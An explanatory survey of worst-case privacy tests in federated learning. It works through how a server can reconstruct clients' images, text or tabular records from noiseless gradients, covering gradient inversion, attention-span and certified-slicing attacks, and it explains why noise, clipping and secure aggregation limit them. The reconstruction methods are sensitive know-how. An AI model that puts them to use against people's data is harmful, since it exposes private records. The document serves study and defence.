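# Worst-case threat models in privacy evaluation of federated learning: noiseless updates and single-example local steps

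## What does a client send, and what does the worst-case test assume about it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends each client the current model, and the client trains it briefly on its own records and sends back only the resulting change in the model. Researchers at Google introduced the technique in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its uses since then: next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, medical models that draw on several hospitals' records, and fraud detection across banks.

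In federated learning, a client's records stay where they are, but the model update it sends to the server depends on them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that someone who holds that update can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it, and researchers have argued since about how far the danger extends to real systems. Much of the evidence comes from worst-case tests, which make the attacker's job easy. In these tests, the server sees a single client's exact update, with no added noise, after one training step, often on a single example. It is hard to say what such a result implies about a deployed system, and the answer depends first on what a client actually sends.

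### One training round

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on shared gradients, describe the round with a handful of symbols. The server picks K clients and sends each the current weights, the numbers that make up the model. A client with N examples divides them into batches of B. For each batch it computes a gradient: a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the model's error on that batch would change if that weight moved. The client then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. That shift is one local step. A full pass over the N examples is an epoch, so a client that makes E epochs takes

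U = E·N/B

local steps before it reports back. A phone with 320 examples and batches of 32 takes 10 steps in one epoch and 50 in five. The server averages the K reports, adjusts the global model and begins the next round.

In FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, the client puts all its examples into one batch and passes over them once. Then B = N and E = 1, which makes U = 1, and the client sends the gradient itself:

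g = (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The sum runs over the B examples, ℓ is the model's error on an example x with correct answer y, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of that error. Many authors use the name more loosely, for any client that sends the gradient of one batch, whether or not the batch holds all the client's data. If B = 1, everything the server receives comes from one record.

In FedAvg (federated averaging) the client takes several steps and sends the total change in its weights, or else the new weights, from which the server can subtract the old ones. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the total for a client that uses the same batch at every step. For three steps it is

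w₀ − w₃ = η · [∇ℓ(w₀) + ∇ℓ(w₁) + ∇ℓ(w₂)]

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. The server knows w₀, which it sent out, and w₃, which came back. It never sees w₁ or w₂. With one step the bracket shrinks to ∇ℓ(w₀), a gradient at weights the server already has, and dividing by η yields it exactly. With more steps, an attacker who treats the total as one gradient at w₀ is solving the wrong equation, and the mismatch grows with the number of steps. This is one reason why so many experiments stop at one. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of attacker models, reports that the classic attacks often work only for FedSGD and struggle with FedAvg.

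### Who is watching, and what they want

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and tries to learn about clients from what it receives. A malicious server also alters the model or the protocol to learn more. For instance, it can craft the weights it sends out so that it can recover an example exactly, even from a large batch. *Learning to Invert* (2022) acknowledges this possibility but assumes an honest-but-curious server. Most papers make the same choice, partly because clients who inspect the model may notice tampering, as Du and colleagues argue.

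The line between honest-but-curious and malicious servers is less sharp than the names suggest. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attack image models whose clients train only a small set of added parameters. Their server prescribes extra trainable components in nearly every layer to record the position of each image patch, and the gradients of those components help the attack a great deal. They call this server honest-but-curious because it fixes the design before training starts, leaves the clients' procedure alone and improves the model's accuracy. A stricter reader would call it malicious, or close to it.

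The attacker's goal also varies. Gradient inversion recovers training examples from the update they produced, typically by searching for an input whose gradient matches the one the client sent. Membership inference has the more modest aim of deciding whether training used a given record, which can still be damaging if, for example, the records all come from a cancer clinic. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, add property inference, in which the attacker learns some general feature of a client's data.

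Researchers usually score image inversions with three measures, which *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the pixels of the original and reconstructed images. It equals 10·log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images and MAX is the largest possible pixel value. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal responses, so a lower score means a closer match.

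*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on an unprotected system trained on handwritten characters, with a PSNR of 32.6, an SSIM of 0.89 and an LPIPS of 0.05. With one form of noise in place, the scores were 7.7, 0.30 and 0.71, and the images were unrecognisable. But on small colour photographs, reconstructions with a PSNR of only 16 were still clearly recognisable, so no single threshold separates successful attacks from failed ones. SSIM can be a poor guide too. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on larger photographs in which a reconstruction with recognisable structure scored 0.387 and one with little more than traces of colour scored 0.343. Valadi and colleagues therefore looked at the images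 as well, and Fan and colleagues asked three volunteers whether the original and the reconstruction showed the same thing.

### Clipping, noise and secure aggregation

A system can change what the server receives, or what it releases, in several ways. Clipping limits the length of an update. In the version that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe for Google's Android keyboard, the phone replaces its update Δ by

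Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update and C the limit. The direction stays the same. Clipping hides little by itself. Its use is that it caps how much any one client can contribute, so that a known amount of noise can cover the contribution.

Differential privacy (DP) is the guarantee that clipping and noise together can buy. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

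Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ near zero, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. The two datasets may instead differ in everything one user contributed. This gives a stronger guarantee and is the usual choice for phones. In the keyboard system, the Gaussian noise added to the sum of the phones' vectors has standard deviation z·C, where z is the noise multiplier and C is the maximum length of each phone's vector. Xu and colleagues report z = 7 and C = 5 for the British English model, which gives a standard deviation of 35.

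The protection that noise provides depends on where it is added as well as how much is added. *Learning to Invert* considers clients who add noise to the gradient before sending it, which protects them from the server (local DP). In the keyboard system, the server adds noise after collecting the updates (central DP). This protects users from anyone who later studies the model, but it does not, on its own, stop the server from reading an update on arrival.

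Secure aggregation fills that gap with a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of many clients' updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) notes that without it, even a server that follows the rules can try to invert one user's gradient.

### Six switches

A worst-case test sets the following conditions in the attacker's favour:

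- The server sees one client's update by itself.
- The update comes from one example, or from a small batch.
- The client took one local step.
- The update carries no noise.
- The attacker knows the weights at which the client computed the gradient.
- Often, the attacker also knows the labels, the correct answers that go with the examples.

Assuming that the attacker knows the weights gives it little extra, since in an ordinary federated system the server sent them. Assuming that it knows the labels is also a weaker assumption than it looks. Valadi and colleagues and Badiya and colleagues both assume this because an attacker can often infer the labels from the gradient. Fan and colleagues inferred every label correctly in batches of 32 photographs and 92% of them in batches of 128. The other four conditions need to be compared with practice.

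No single deployment is typical, so the table compares the test with two kinds of deployment. The keyboard column is based on Xu and colleagues. The last column draws on a survey of practice by Fan and colleagues, which covers published applications, mostly medical, and the default settings of common software libraries.

| Condition | Worst-case test | Google's keyboard models, 2023 | Published applications, mostly medical |
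|---|---|---|---|
| What the server sees | One client's update | A sum over at least 6,500 clients a round; secure aggregation hid the single updates for two models | Usually each client's update; few use cryptography |
| Data behind the update | One example or a small batch | The user's local data, in batches | Batches of 16 to 64 |
| Local steps | One | One per batch | Most often one step or one epoch |
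| Noise | None | Clipping on the phone, noise at the server | DP in 6 of 89 papers |
| Weights known to the server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labels known to the server | Often | Not supplied | Not supplied |

The last column is closer to the worst-case test than the test's critics tend to allow. A hospital network with no secure aggregation and no noise already meets two of the test's assumptions, and if its clients report after one step it meets a third, leaving only the assumption about the batch. The evidence for that column is thin, though, because Fan and colleagues found that most papers describe their local steps vaguely, and they cite only three papers for the common values. The keyboard column is further from the test, but of its more than twenty models with a DP guarantee, only two also used secure aggregation. The rest relied on Google's own conduct to keep the server from inspecting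 individual noiseless updates.

Google has since changed the design. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, now in production for the same keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data to secure server-side hardware, which releases only results with DP noise. Outsiders can check which programs the hardware may run. The client sends no update, so a test that starts from one client's gradient does not correspond to anything in this system unless the hardware fails. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a system for farms in which clients still send their weights, but secure hardware keeps each client's contribution encrypted and adds noise to the aggregate before releasing it.

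### How common the setting is

Fan and colleagues compare the settings of nine earlier attacks in a table, listing the most demanding configuration where a paper used several. Seven attacks are listed with one local step and two with five. Three are listed with a batch size of one. The table slightly overstates how many attacks were tested only with one local step, because one of the seven is *Inverting Gradients* (2020) by Geiping and colleagues, who also ran tests with several. Du and colleagues criticize papers for assuming that a client puts all its data into one batch and updates the model once, when practical clients work through many small batches over several epochs.

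Despite this criticism, *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, still describes evaluating a single client after a single step as standard in the literature. It argues that if an attack succeeds against one client, all clients are vulnerable. That follows if every client's report is exposed in the same way, but not if the server sees only sums of the reports. The paper's own experiments use batches of eight sequences.

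Other papers from 2026 assume a single step more often than a single example. Badiya and colleagues default to one step on one image to isolate what leaks per example, but also test larger batches and FedAvg. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attack a single FedSGD round with a passive server and recover 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. Their attack requires a particular form of first layer, but it shows that "one step" and "one example" are separate assumptions.

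Papers that propose defences also vary in their test settings. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, simulate three clients that each take one step with a batch of 16. Their model uses old-fashioned sigmoid activations because these make inversion easier. Guo and colleagues measure accuracy after training with five local epochs and batches of 50 or 100, but measure privacy by reconstructing 50 images at a batch size of one. Their accuracy and privacy figures therefore come from different systems. This is defensible if the aim is to make the attack as easy as possible, but a reader who skims the results could easily assume that both sets of figures apply to the same system.

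### Two meanings of "worst case"

In differential privacy, the worst case is part of the mathematical definition. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, however unusual the records. It places no conditions on the attacker, so it limits what any attacker can infer from the output, regardless of their knowledge or computing time. With clipping and noise in place, it holds whether a client takes one local step or a hundred. The guarantee covers only the procedure's output, which in the keyboard system is the model. It does not protect against a server that reads the updates before the noise is added.

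In the experimental literature, "worst case" refers to a choice of setting. Valadi and colleagues use the term this way when they distinguish diagnostic tests, which aim to expose worst-case vulnerabilities, from conditions representative of production. The setting favours the attacker, but the data and the attack are usually ordinary. Badiya and colleagues report averages over ten users, with three reconstructions for each image. Guo and colleagues use 50 images and one well-known attack from 2020. A different image or a better attack might reveal more.

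An experimenter could grant the attacker more than the six switches cover. Du and colleagues rank attackers' assumptions on six levels, from basic information such as the model and the gradient, through knowledge of how the client's data are distributed, up to malicious behaviour. A test can have every switch set in the attacker's favour and still be near the bottom of that ranking. Du and colleagues say a server typically lacks the client's learning rate and batch size, while Fan and colleagues count them among the things the basic protocol gives it. In the keyboard system, the client's learning rate is one of the settings of the overall training algorithm, which supports Fan and colleagues on the learning rate at least.

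## Why can one noiseless gradient reveal the example behind it?

Most image classifiers have far more weights than an image has pixels, so the gradient from a single example usually contains more numbers than the example. That alone is not enough to recover the example, because a deep network thoroughly scrambles its input. But in one very common type of layer, the gradient depends on the layer's input so simply that the input can be recovered by division.

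### One example in a linear layer

A linear layer, also known as a fully connected layer, multiplies its input x by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases:

z = Wx + b

Each output zᵢ comes from one neuron, which has its own row of W and its own bias. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the model's error changes with zᵢ. Everything later in the network, including the comparison with the correct answer, affects this layer's gradient only through the δᵢ values.

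The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies xⱼ on its way into zᵢ. A small increase in Wᵢⱼ therefore moves zᵢ by xⱼ times that increase, and the error by δᵢ·xⱼ times it. The bias enters zᵢ directly. So

∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ·xⱼ  and  ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

Row i of the weight gradient is the whole input x multiplied by δᵢ, and entry i of the bias gradient is δᵢ. Dividing the row by that entry gives x.

Suppose a client's only example is x = (2, −1, 3), and δ = 0.5 at some neuron. The client sends the row (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias entry 0.5. The server divides the row by the bias entry and gets (2, −1, 3).

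The server can do this division without knowing W, the label or the rest of the network. It does not need the learning rate either, because a client that reports its weight change after one local step has multiplied every entry by the same number, which cancels in the division. Clipping cancels for the same reason. The server needs only one neuron with a non-zero δ. Many networks pass z through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron with a negative zᵢ then has no influence on the error, so both its entries are zero and the server cannot use them.

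Phong and colleagues had described the single-layer case by 2017. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) extended it in *Inverting Gradients* to networks that begin with several fully connected layers. The gradients determine the network's input uniquely if each of those layers has at least one non-zero δ. Only the last of the layers needs a bias, because a server that knows the weights can work back from that layer to the first.

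Few image networks begin with a fully connected layer, but many end with one. Applying the division to that last layer recovers the features that the earlier layers extracted from the image, and the label can be found from the same layer's gradient. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, δ for each class is the probability the model gave it, minus one if the class is correct. If the model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the δs are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. Each row of the weight gradient is the same list of features multiplied by its class's δ, so the correct class's row points in the opposite direction from all the others. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses that row to identify the label before it tries to recover the image.

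### Two examples in one gradient

Suppose the client also has a second example, (0, 4, 1), with δ = −0.25 at the same neuron. It contributes (0, −1, −0.25) to the row and −0.25 to the bias entry. The server receives the sums, (1, −1.5, 1.25) and 0.25, and their ratio is (4, −6, 5), which matches neither example. If the client averages instead of summing, it halves both quantities and the ratio stays the same.

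The ratio is a weighted sum of the examples, where each example's weight is its δ divided by the sum of all the δs. The weights always add up to one, but some can be negative, so the result may fall well outside the range of the data. Here the weights are 2 and −1, and the middle entry is −6, although the true values are −1 and 4.

This mixing protects a small batch only weakly, because different neurons mix the examples in different proportions. If the second example does not activate a neuron, that neuron's gradient entries expose the first example exactly as before. The server does not know which neurons these are, but it can search for them.

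*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) describes such a search. With b examples in the batch, every row of the weight gradient is a linear combination of those examples, so the gradient has rank at most b. Standard methods quickly find a set of b vectors that would produce the gradient, but infinitely many sets fit. The ReLU helps to identify the right one. In a newly initialized network, each example switches off about half the neurons, so about half the entries in the true table of δs are zero. A wrong set of vectors nearly always implies a table with far fewer zeros.

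The attack draws b − 1 neurons at random. If one example switched all of them off, their rows determine that example's δ at every neuron in the layer, up to a scale factor that the bias gradient supplies. By the paper's formula, about one draw in 50 works for a batch of 10, and about one in 670,000 for a batch of 25, which is still practical on a graphics processor. The attack recovered batches of up to about 25 full-size photographs exactly, in around a minute each, from fully connected networks up to 2,000 neurons wide. The computation grows exponentially with batch size, so the method could in principle recover much larger batches but would take too long in practice.

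### Guessing the input of a deeper network

If the network starts with another kind of layer, no simple ratio gives the image, but the server can still estimate it with a method called gradient matching. The server knows the model and its weights, so it can compute the gradient that any candidate input would have produced. It starts with random noise as the candidate, compares the resulting gradient with the one the client sent, and adjusts the candidate to bring the two closer.

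Suppose a model with a single weight predicts w·x with w = 1, the correct answer is 0, and the error is half the squared prediction. The gradient with respect to w is then x², so a client with x = 3 sends 9. An attacker can search for x by adjusting a guess until its gradient matches. A guess of 2 gives 4, which is too low, a guess of 2.5 gives 6.25, and the search climbs towards 3. But a search that starts at −2 ends at −3, which also gives 9, so a match means only that the guess is one of the inputs that fit. A real network supplies many such equations, which rules out most false solutions, but the search can also get stuck before it reaches any solution.

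Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, first showed that this could recover whole training examples. Researchers already knew that gradients could reveal which words a client had used, or some general property of a batch, and that a generative model could use them to produce lookalike images. Zhu and colleagues searched for the example itself. They adjusted an input x′ and a label y′ together to solve

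minimise ‖∇ℓ(x′, y′) − g‖²

where g is the gradient from the client. They tested handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and faces, and the recovered images were almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels.

The conditions favoured the attack, even for a worst-case test. The weights were random, as they are before training starts. The search needs second derivatives, so the experimenters replaced the network's ReLUs with smooth sigmoid functions. They also removed its strides, the steps by which a layer skips over pixels. For batches, they had to update one candidate image at a time, because reordering the images doesn't change the gradient and the search could not otherwise settle on an order. Their largest batch had eight images. They also recovered three sentences from a conference website, nearly word for word, from the gradients of the language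 model BERT. This shows that text can leak this way, but three sentences are too few to estimate how often it does.

Geiping and colleagues kept the search and changed how it measures agreement. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while its direction carries information about what the example looks like. Their objective is

minimise 1 − ⟨∇ℓ(x, y), g⟩ / (‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖ · ‖g‖) + α·TV(x)

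over images x with pixel values between 0 and 1. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point the same way. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckled images. The constant α sets how much that penalty counts. They also replaced L-BFGS, the search algorithm in the earlier work, with one called Adam, and fed it only the sign of each derivative.

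On the small, smooth, untrained network from the 2019 paper, the old method did much better than the new one, with an average PSNR of 46 against 18. On an untrained ResNet, a standard deep image network with ReLUs, the old method scored 10 and the new one 20. Geiping and colleagues also tested removing their changes one at a time, using ten images and a trained ResNet. The full method scored 20.1, compared with 15.1 when the squared distance replaced the cosine and 5.1 when L-BFGS replaced Adam. Dropping the total-variation term made almost no difference. The search algorithm therefore mattered most, so failed attacks should be interpreted with caution, because the gradient may still contain an image that a particular search could not find.

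Averages also hide large differences between images. When Geiping and colleagues inverted gradients from a 152-layer ResNet, they recovered an easily recognisable photograph of two fish but almost nothing usable of a photograph of a black swan.

Both methods are now baselines. *SPEAR* compares its exact recovery of a batch of 20 with the approximate images that the 2020 method produces from the same gradient.

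### Why text leaks differently

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding table that has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Gradient matching works poorly here because tokens are discrete, so a guess can't be adjusted slightly. But an attacker can test every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has about 50,000 of them.

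The gradient of the embedding table is the easiest part to read, because its non-zero rows list the tokens that the client used. If the word "cat" does not occur in a batch, changing the row for "cat" does not affect the model's output, so that row of the gradient is zero. The list does not show how often a word occurs or in what order. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) starts from such a list. In the paper's illustration, a search guided by a language model first assembles "The mouse chases the cat" from the list, and a second stage has to swap the animals. The missing order is the main limit on what the list reveals, although the vocabulary of a medical or legal text can be sensitive by itself.

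There is an important exception. Many models use a single table both to look up input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. *AF-Muon* (2026), a paper about training algorithms, writes the gradient of a tied table as a sum:

G = G_in + G_out

G_in comes from the lookup, so its rows are zero for every token that does not occur in the example. G_out comes from the scoring, which assigns some probability to every token in the vocabulary, so nearly all its rows are non-zero. The server receives only the sum of the two, in which G_out masks the zero rows that would have shown which tokens were absent.

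Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tying in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. With Pythia-160M, which has separate tables, they identified 866 of the 921 different tokens in a set of film reviews, with no false positives. With GPT-2, which has a tied table, they took the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients as candidates. These included 875 of 906 tokens, but only 21% of the candidates were right. The list still narrows 50,000 possibilities to about 4,000. They add that ties are standard in the smaller models most likely to train on users' own devices, so the exception may cover many of the cases that matter.

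Even with separate tables, the rule can miss a few tokens. A sentence's last token is often only a prediction target, not an input, so it leaves no trace in the input table. *AEGIS* notes that masking, cancellation between occurrences or limited numerical precision can also zero the row of a token that did occur.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a linear layer's gradient contains only combinations of the layer's inputs, and it does not need the embedding table's gradient. In the example with two records, every neuron's row is a weighted sum of (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1), so it lies in the plane through those two vectors. Two neurons that mix the records differently are enough to determine the plane. A server with a list of possible inputs can then check whether each one lies in the plane, as (0, 4, 1) does and (1, 1, 1) does not. With a third, independent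 record, the rows would span the three-dimensional space and every candidate would pass this test.

The candidates are the tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The attack uses the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because these layers begin by multiplying the token embeddings by tables of weights. If each embedding has d numbers and the batch contains fewer than d tokens in total, the gradient of such a table spans a subspace with fewer than d dimensions. The embeddings of the client's tokens lie in that subspace, while a random d-dimensional vector almost certainly does not.

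The attacker uses the gradient of the first attention layer to find which tokens occurred, and in GPT-2 also at which positions, then uses that of the second to assemble them into sentences. In models such as GPT-2, the internal state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can build sentences from left to right, extending each correct beginning with every candidate token and keeping the extensions that pass the test. In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first layer narrowed the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left only the 32 correct ones.

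*DAGER*'s main experiments used an honest-but-curious server and clients that took one FedSGD step to fine-tune a model for sentence classification. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores averaged over 100 batches. ROUGE-1 measures the percentage overlap in individual words between the original and recovered text.

| Model and dataset | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (d = 768), CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
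| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMa-2 7B (d = 4,096), CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMa-2 7B, SST-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| LLaMa-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The collapse comes when the number of tokens nears d, which is why the larger model leaks more. It comes sooner on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, whose sentences are longer. With GPT-2, *DAGER* scored 100 on CoLA for both single sentences and batches of eight, while LAMP, an earlier attack that uses gradient matching, scored 73 on single sentences and 9 on batches of eight. BERT is harder to attack because it processes text in both directions, so the attacker cannot check a sentence from left to right. *DAGER*'s scores on BERT fell to between 37 and 74 at a batch size of eight.

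Shrikanth and colleagues report that *DAGER* recovered no complete sentence in any test, including some with far fewer tokens than d. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the scoring. Their models were trained to predict the next token, a task in which the last token of a sentence does not affect the attention gradients. The researchers count a sentence as recovered only if every token is right, so a recovery that lacks just the final full stop scores zero. *DAGER* scores above 99 on the same task when measured by word overlap. The overlap score is probably more relevant to a client whose medical note has leaked.

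### How an attacker can know that a recovery is correct

An attacker who reconstructs a face or a sentence can usually tell whether it makes sense, but a row of numbers offers no such check. Nothing about (4, −6, 5) shows that it is a mixture of two records. This has contributed to an impression that tabular data is safer. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that certifies its own results.

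This attack makes a stronger assumption about the server than the other attacks here. The server is malicious and sends clients weights it chooses, though it cannot change the model's architecture. The server knows the range of each feature but nothing else about the data. Clients use the weights without checking them and return the gradient of their entire dataset after one step.

The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same row of weights, w, and a different bias. A neuron is active for a record x when w·x plus the bias is positive. Two neurons with neighbouring biases are active for the same records, except those in a narrow slice where only one is active. The server also sets the later layers so that each record has the same δ at every active neuron, after a rescaling that the server knows. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's then leaves only the contributions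 of records in the slice.

In the running example, a neuron active for both records has a weight gradient of (1, −1.5, 1.25) and a bias gradient of 0.25. The neighbouring neuron, active only for the first record, has gradients of (1, −0.5, 1.5) and 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0, −1, −0.25) for the weights and −0.25 for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives the second record, (0, 4, 1).

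This works only if the slice holds a single record, so the server has to check that it does. It runs another round with new random weights for the last layer, which changes all the δs, and cuts the slice more finely. The certificate is a test of whether the old sum is a linear combination of the new vectors. Suppose both records were in one slice, with the sum (1, −1.5, 1.25), and that their new δs are 0.2 and 0.3. If the finer cut fails to separate them, the server gets 0.2·(2, −1, 3) + 0.3·(0, 4, 1) = (0.4, 1, 0.9), and the old sum is not a multiple of that, so the test fails. If the cut succeeds, the server gets (0.4, −0.2, 0.6) and (0, 1.2, 0.3) separately, and the old sum is a linear combination of these, so the test passes.

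Diana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a slice passes only if the finer cut has separated all its records. The proof assumes that no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others, along with milder conditions on the error measure and the random weights. The assumption about the records concerns data the server has not seen, and it fails for any slice with more records than features.

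In the main experiment, a client held 2,048 Californian census records and trained a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The new attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and certified them all by the twelfth, with no false recoveries. The best earlier attack of this kind needed 20 rounds, even with information about how close together the records were. After four rounds, the earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart. The new attack also recovered every record in a set of house sales and a set of small photographs. Rounding errors prevented full recovery on a set of smartphone motion readings, even though the experimenters used double precision.

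These results need gradients from about a dozen rounds, not just one. The client has to use the same data in every round and accept a first layer in which every neuron has identical weights.

### What each method depends on

The attacks share the setting of a worst-case test but rely on different parts of it.

| Method | Exact gradient values | Number of examples | Knowledge of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
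| Ratio of weight and bias gradients | Needed | One per neuron | Not needed |
| Search for switched-off neurons | Needed | Up to about 25 in practice | Needed to check candidates |
| Gradient matching | Small errors blur the result | Best with one or a few | Needed |
| Non-zero embedding rows | Needed, since absent tokens must give exact zeros | Any number, but yields only a pooled list of tokens | Not needed |
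| Span test on attention gradients | Rounding is tolerable | Total tokens must stay below d | Needed |
| Certified slicing | Needed; even rounding can hurt | 2,048 records in one test | The server chooses them |

The number of examples an attack can handle varies so much between methods that "small batch" has no fixed meaning. Sixty-four short sentences are few enough for an attack on LLaMa-2 but too many for one on GPT-2 if they come from film reviews, and two records are too many for a plain ratio of gradients. The most common requirement is an exact gradient, which is also the easiest requirement for a client to remove. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) observes that a small amount of added noise spoils the reconstructions of attacks that preceded its own.

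## Why test this setting, and from which side does it bound the risk?

A little noise stops most of these attacks. The usual justification for testing without it is that a setting made easy for the attacker gives an upper bound on the risk. On this argument, a server could learn at least as much from one example's exact gradient as from a real client's update. Geiping and colleagues reasoned this way when they called their single-image experiments "an upper bound on the reconstruction quality" for clients with several images. The reasoning is sound in some cases, but it concerns the best possible attack, and an experiment measures only the particular attack it tests.

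Suppose that an attack's score is its expected success, such as the share of records it recovers to within some tolerance. The argument for worst-case testing then rests on a chain:

tested attack in deployment ≤ best attack in deployment ≤ best attack in the worst case

The best attack is the best of all possible strategies, including those nobody has invented yet. It does at least as well as any tested attack, so a success on a real system always gives a lower bound on that system's risk. If someone recovers a tenth of the scans behind a hospital network's actual updates, the risk in that network is at least a tenth.

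If the deployed system is no easier to attack than the worst case, an upper limit on risk proved for the worst case also holds for deployment. For example, a proof that no attack on a single noiseless gradient could recover more than 1% of records would mean that no attack on the deployed system could do so either. But the assumption that the deployed system is no easier to attack needs its own proof, and whether that proof works depends on how the deployment differs from the test.

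### When a poorer view cannot help the attacker

Let Z be what the server sees in the worst case and Z′ what it sees in deployment. Suppose that Z′ = f(Z, R), where f is a fixed procedure and R is randomness unrelated to the client's data. An attacker who holds Z can then draw a fresh R, compute f(Z, R) and run the attack that works best in deployment. For every possible client record, f(Z, R) has the same distribution as the real deployed view, so the attack succeeds just as often. Attacks that use Z directly may succeed more often.

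Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, proves it in one line. If d stands for a rule that turns a view into a guess, and risk is the expected loss from guessing wrongly, then

lowest risk from Z′ = min over d′ of Risk(Z, d′ after f) ≥ min over d of Risk(Z, d) = lowest risk from Z

The search on the right covers a larger set of rules, so its minimum cannot be higher.

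For independent noise R, Z is the gradient g and Z′ is g + R. A server that receives g can add the noise itself, so noise can never help the best attack. Clipping can't help it either, because the server can compute any fixed function of g. In differential privacy this is the post-processing property, which *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) treats as a natural requirement for any notion of privacy. *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) applies it to membership inference, where processing an output cannot lower the smallest error rate an attacker can achieve.

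The proof ignores computing time, and van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work. This hardly matters for noise, which takes little computation to draw. The choice of score matters more, because some measures of leakage, unlike expected success, can rise when someone processes the output further. These measures disregard the most revealing outputs as long as they are rare. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) gives an example with a secret that has four equally likely values. When the measure may disregard outputs with a total probability of 10%, the leakage is log(10/9), which is close to zero. Post-processing can raise it to log 4, the most that any mechanism can reveal about such a secret. The attacker gains no information, and the processing only moves revealing outputs out of the part that the measure disregards.

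### The other examples in a batch

Now let the target be one record, x₁, in a batch of B, so that g is the average of B gradients. If the other records are independent of x₁, they act like noise. An attacker who has only ∇ℓ(x₁) can draw B − 1 records from the same population, compute their gradients at the known weights and average them in. The result has the same distribution as the real update, so the single-example gradient is at least as useful as the batch average for finding x₁. No real attacker knows the population exactly, but this comparison is between the best possible attacks, which can use the true distribution.

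Real clients often violate the independence assumption. The photographs on one phone tend to show the same few people, and the patients of one clinic may share a diagnosis. Suppose each of a client's 16 records equals some personal trait plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. One exact record then reveals the trait with a standard error of 1, while the average of all 16 reveals it with a standard error of 0.25, so the batch leaks more than any one record if the trait is the secret.

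In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) found that when every record in a batch shared a sensitive attribute, larger batches increased the risk in all four kinds of attack they tried. Their attacker computes gradients on sample data, trains a model to predict the attribute from them, and applies the model to the client's gradient. In one test, the attacker inferred gender from gradients on census records with the gender column removed. Using 100 sample records, it reached an AUROC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test on one example therefore does not give an upper bound on what a batch reveals about the person or institution behind it.

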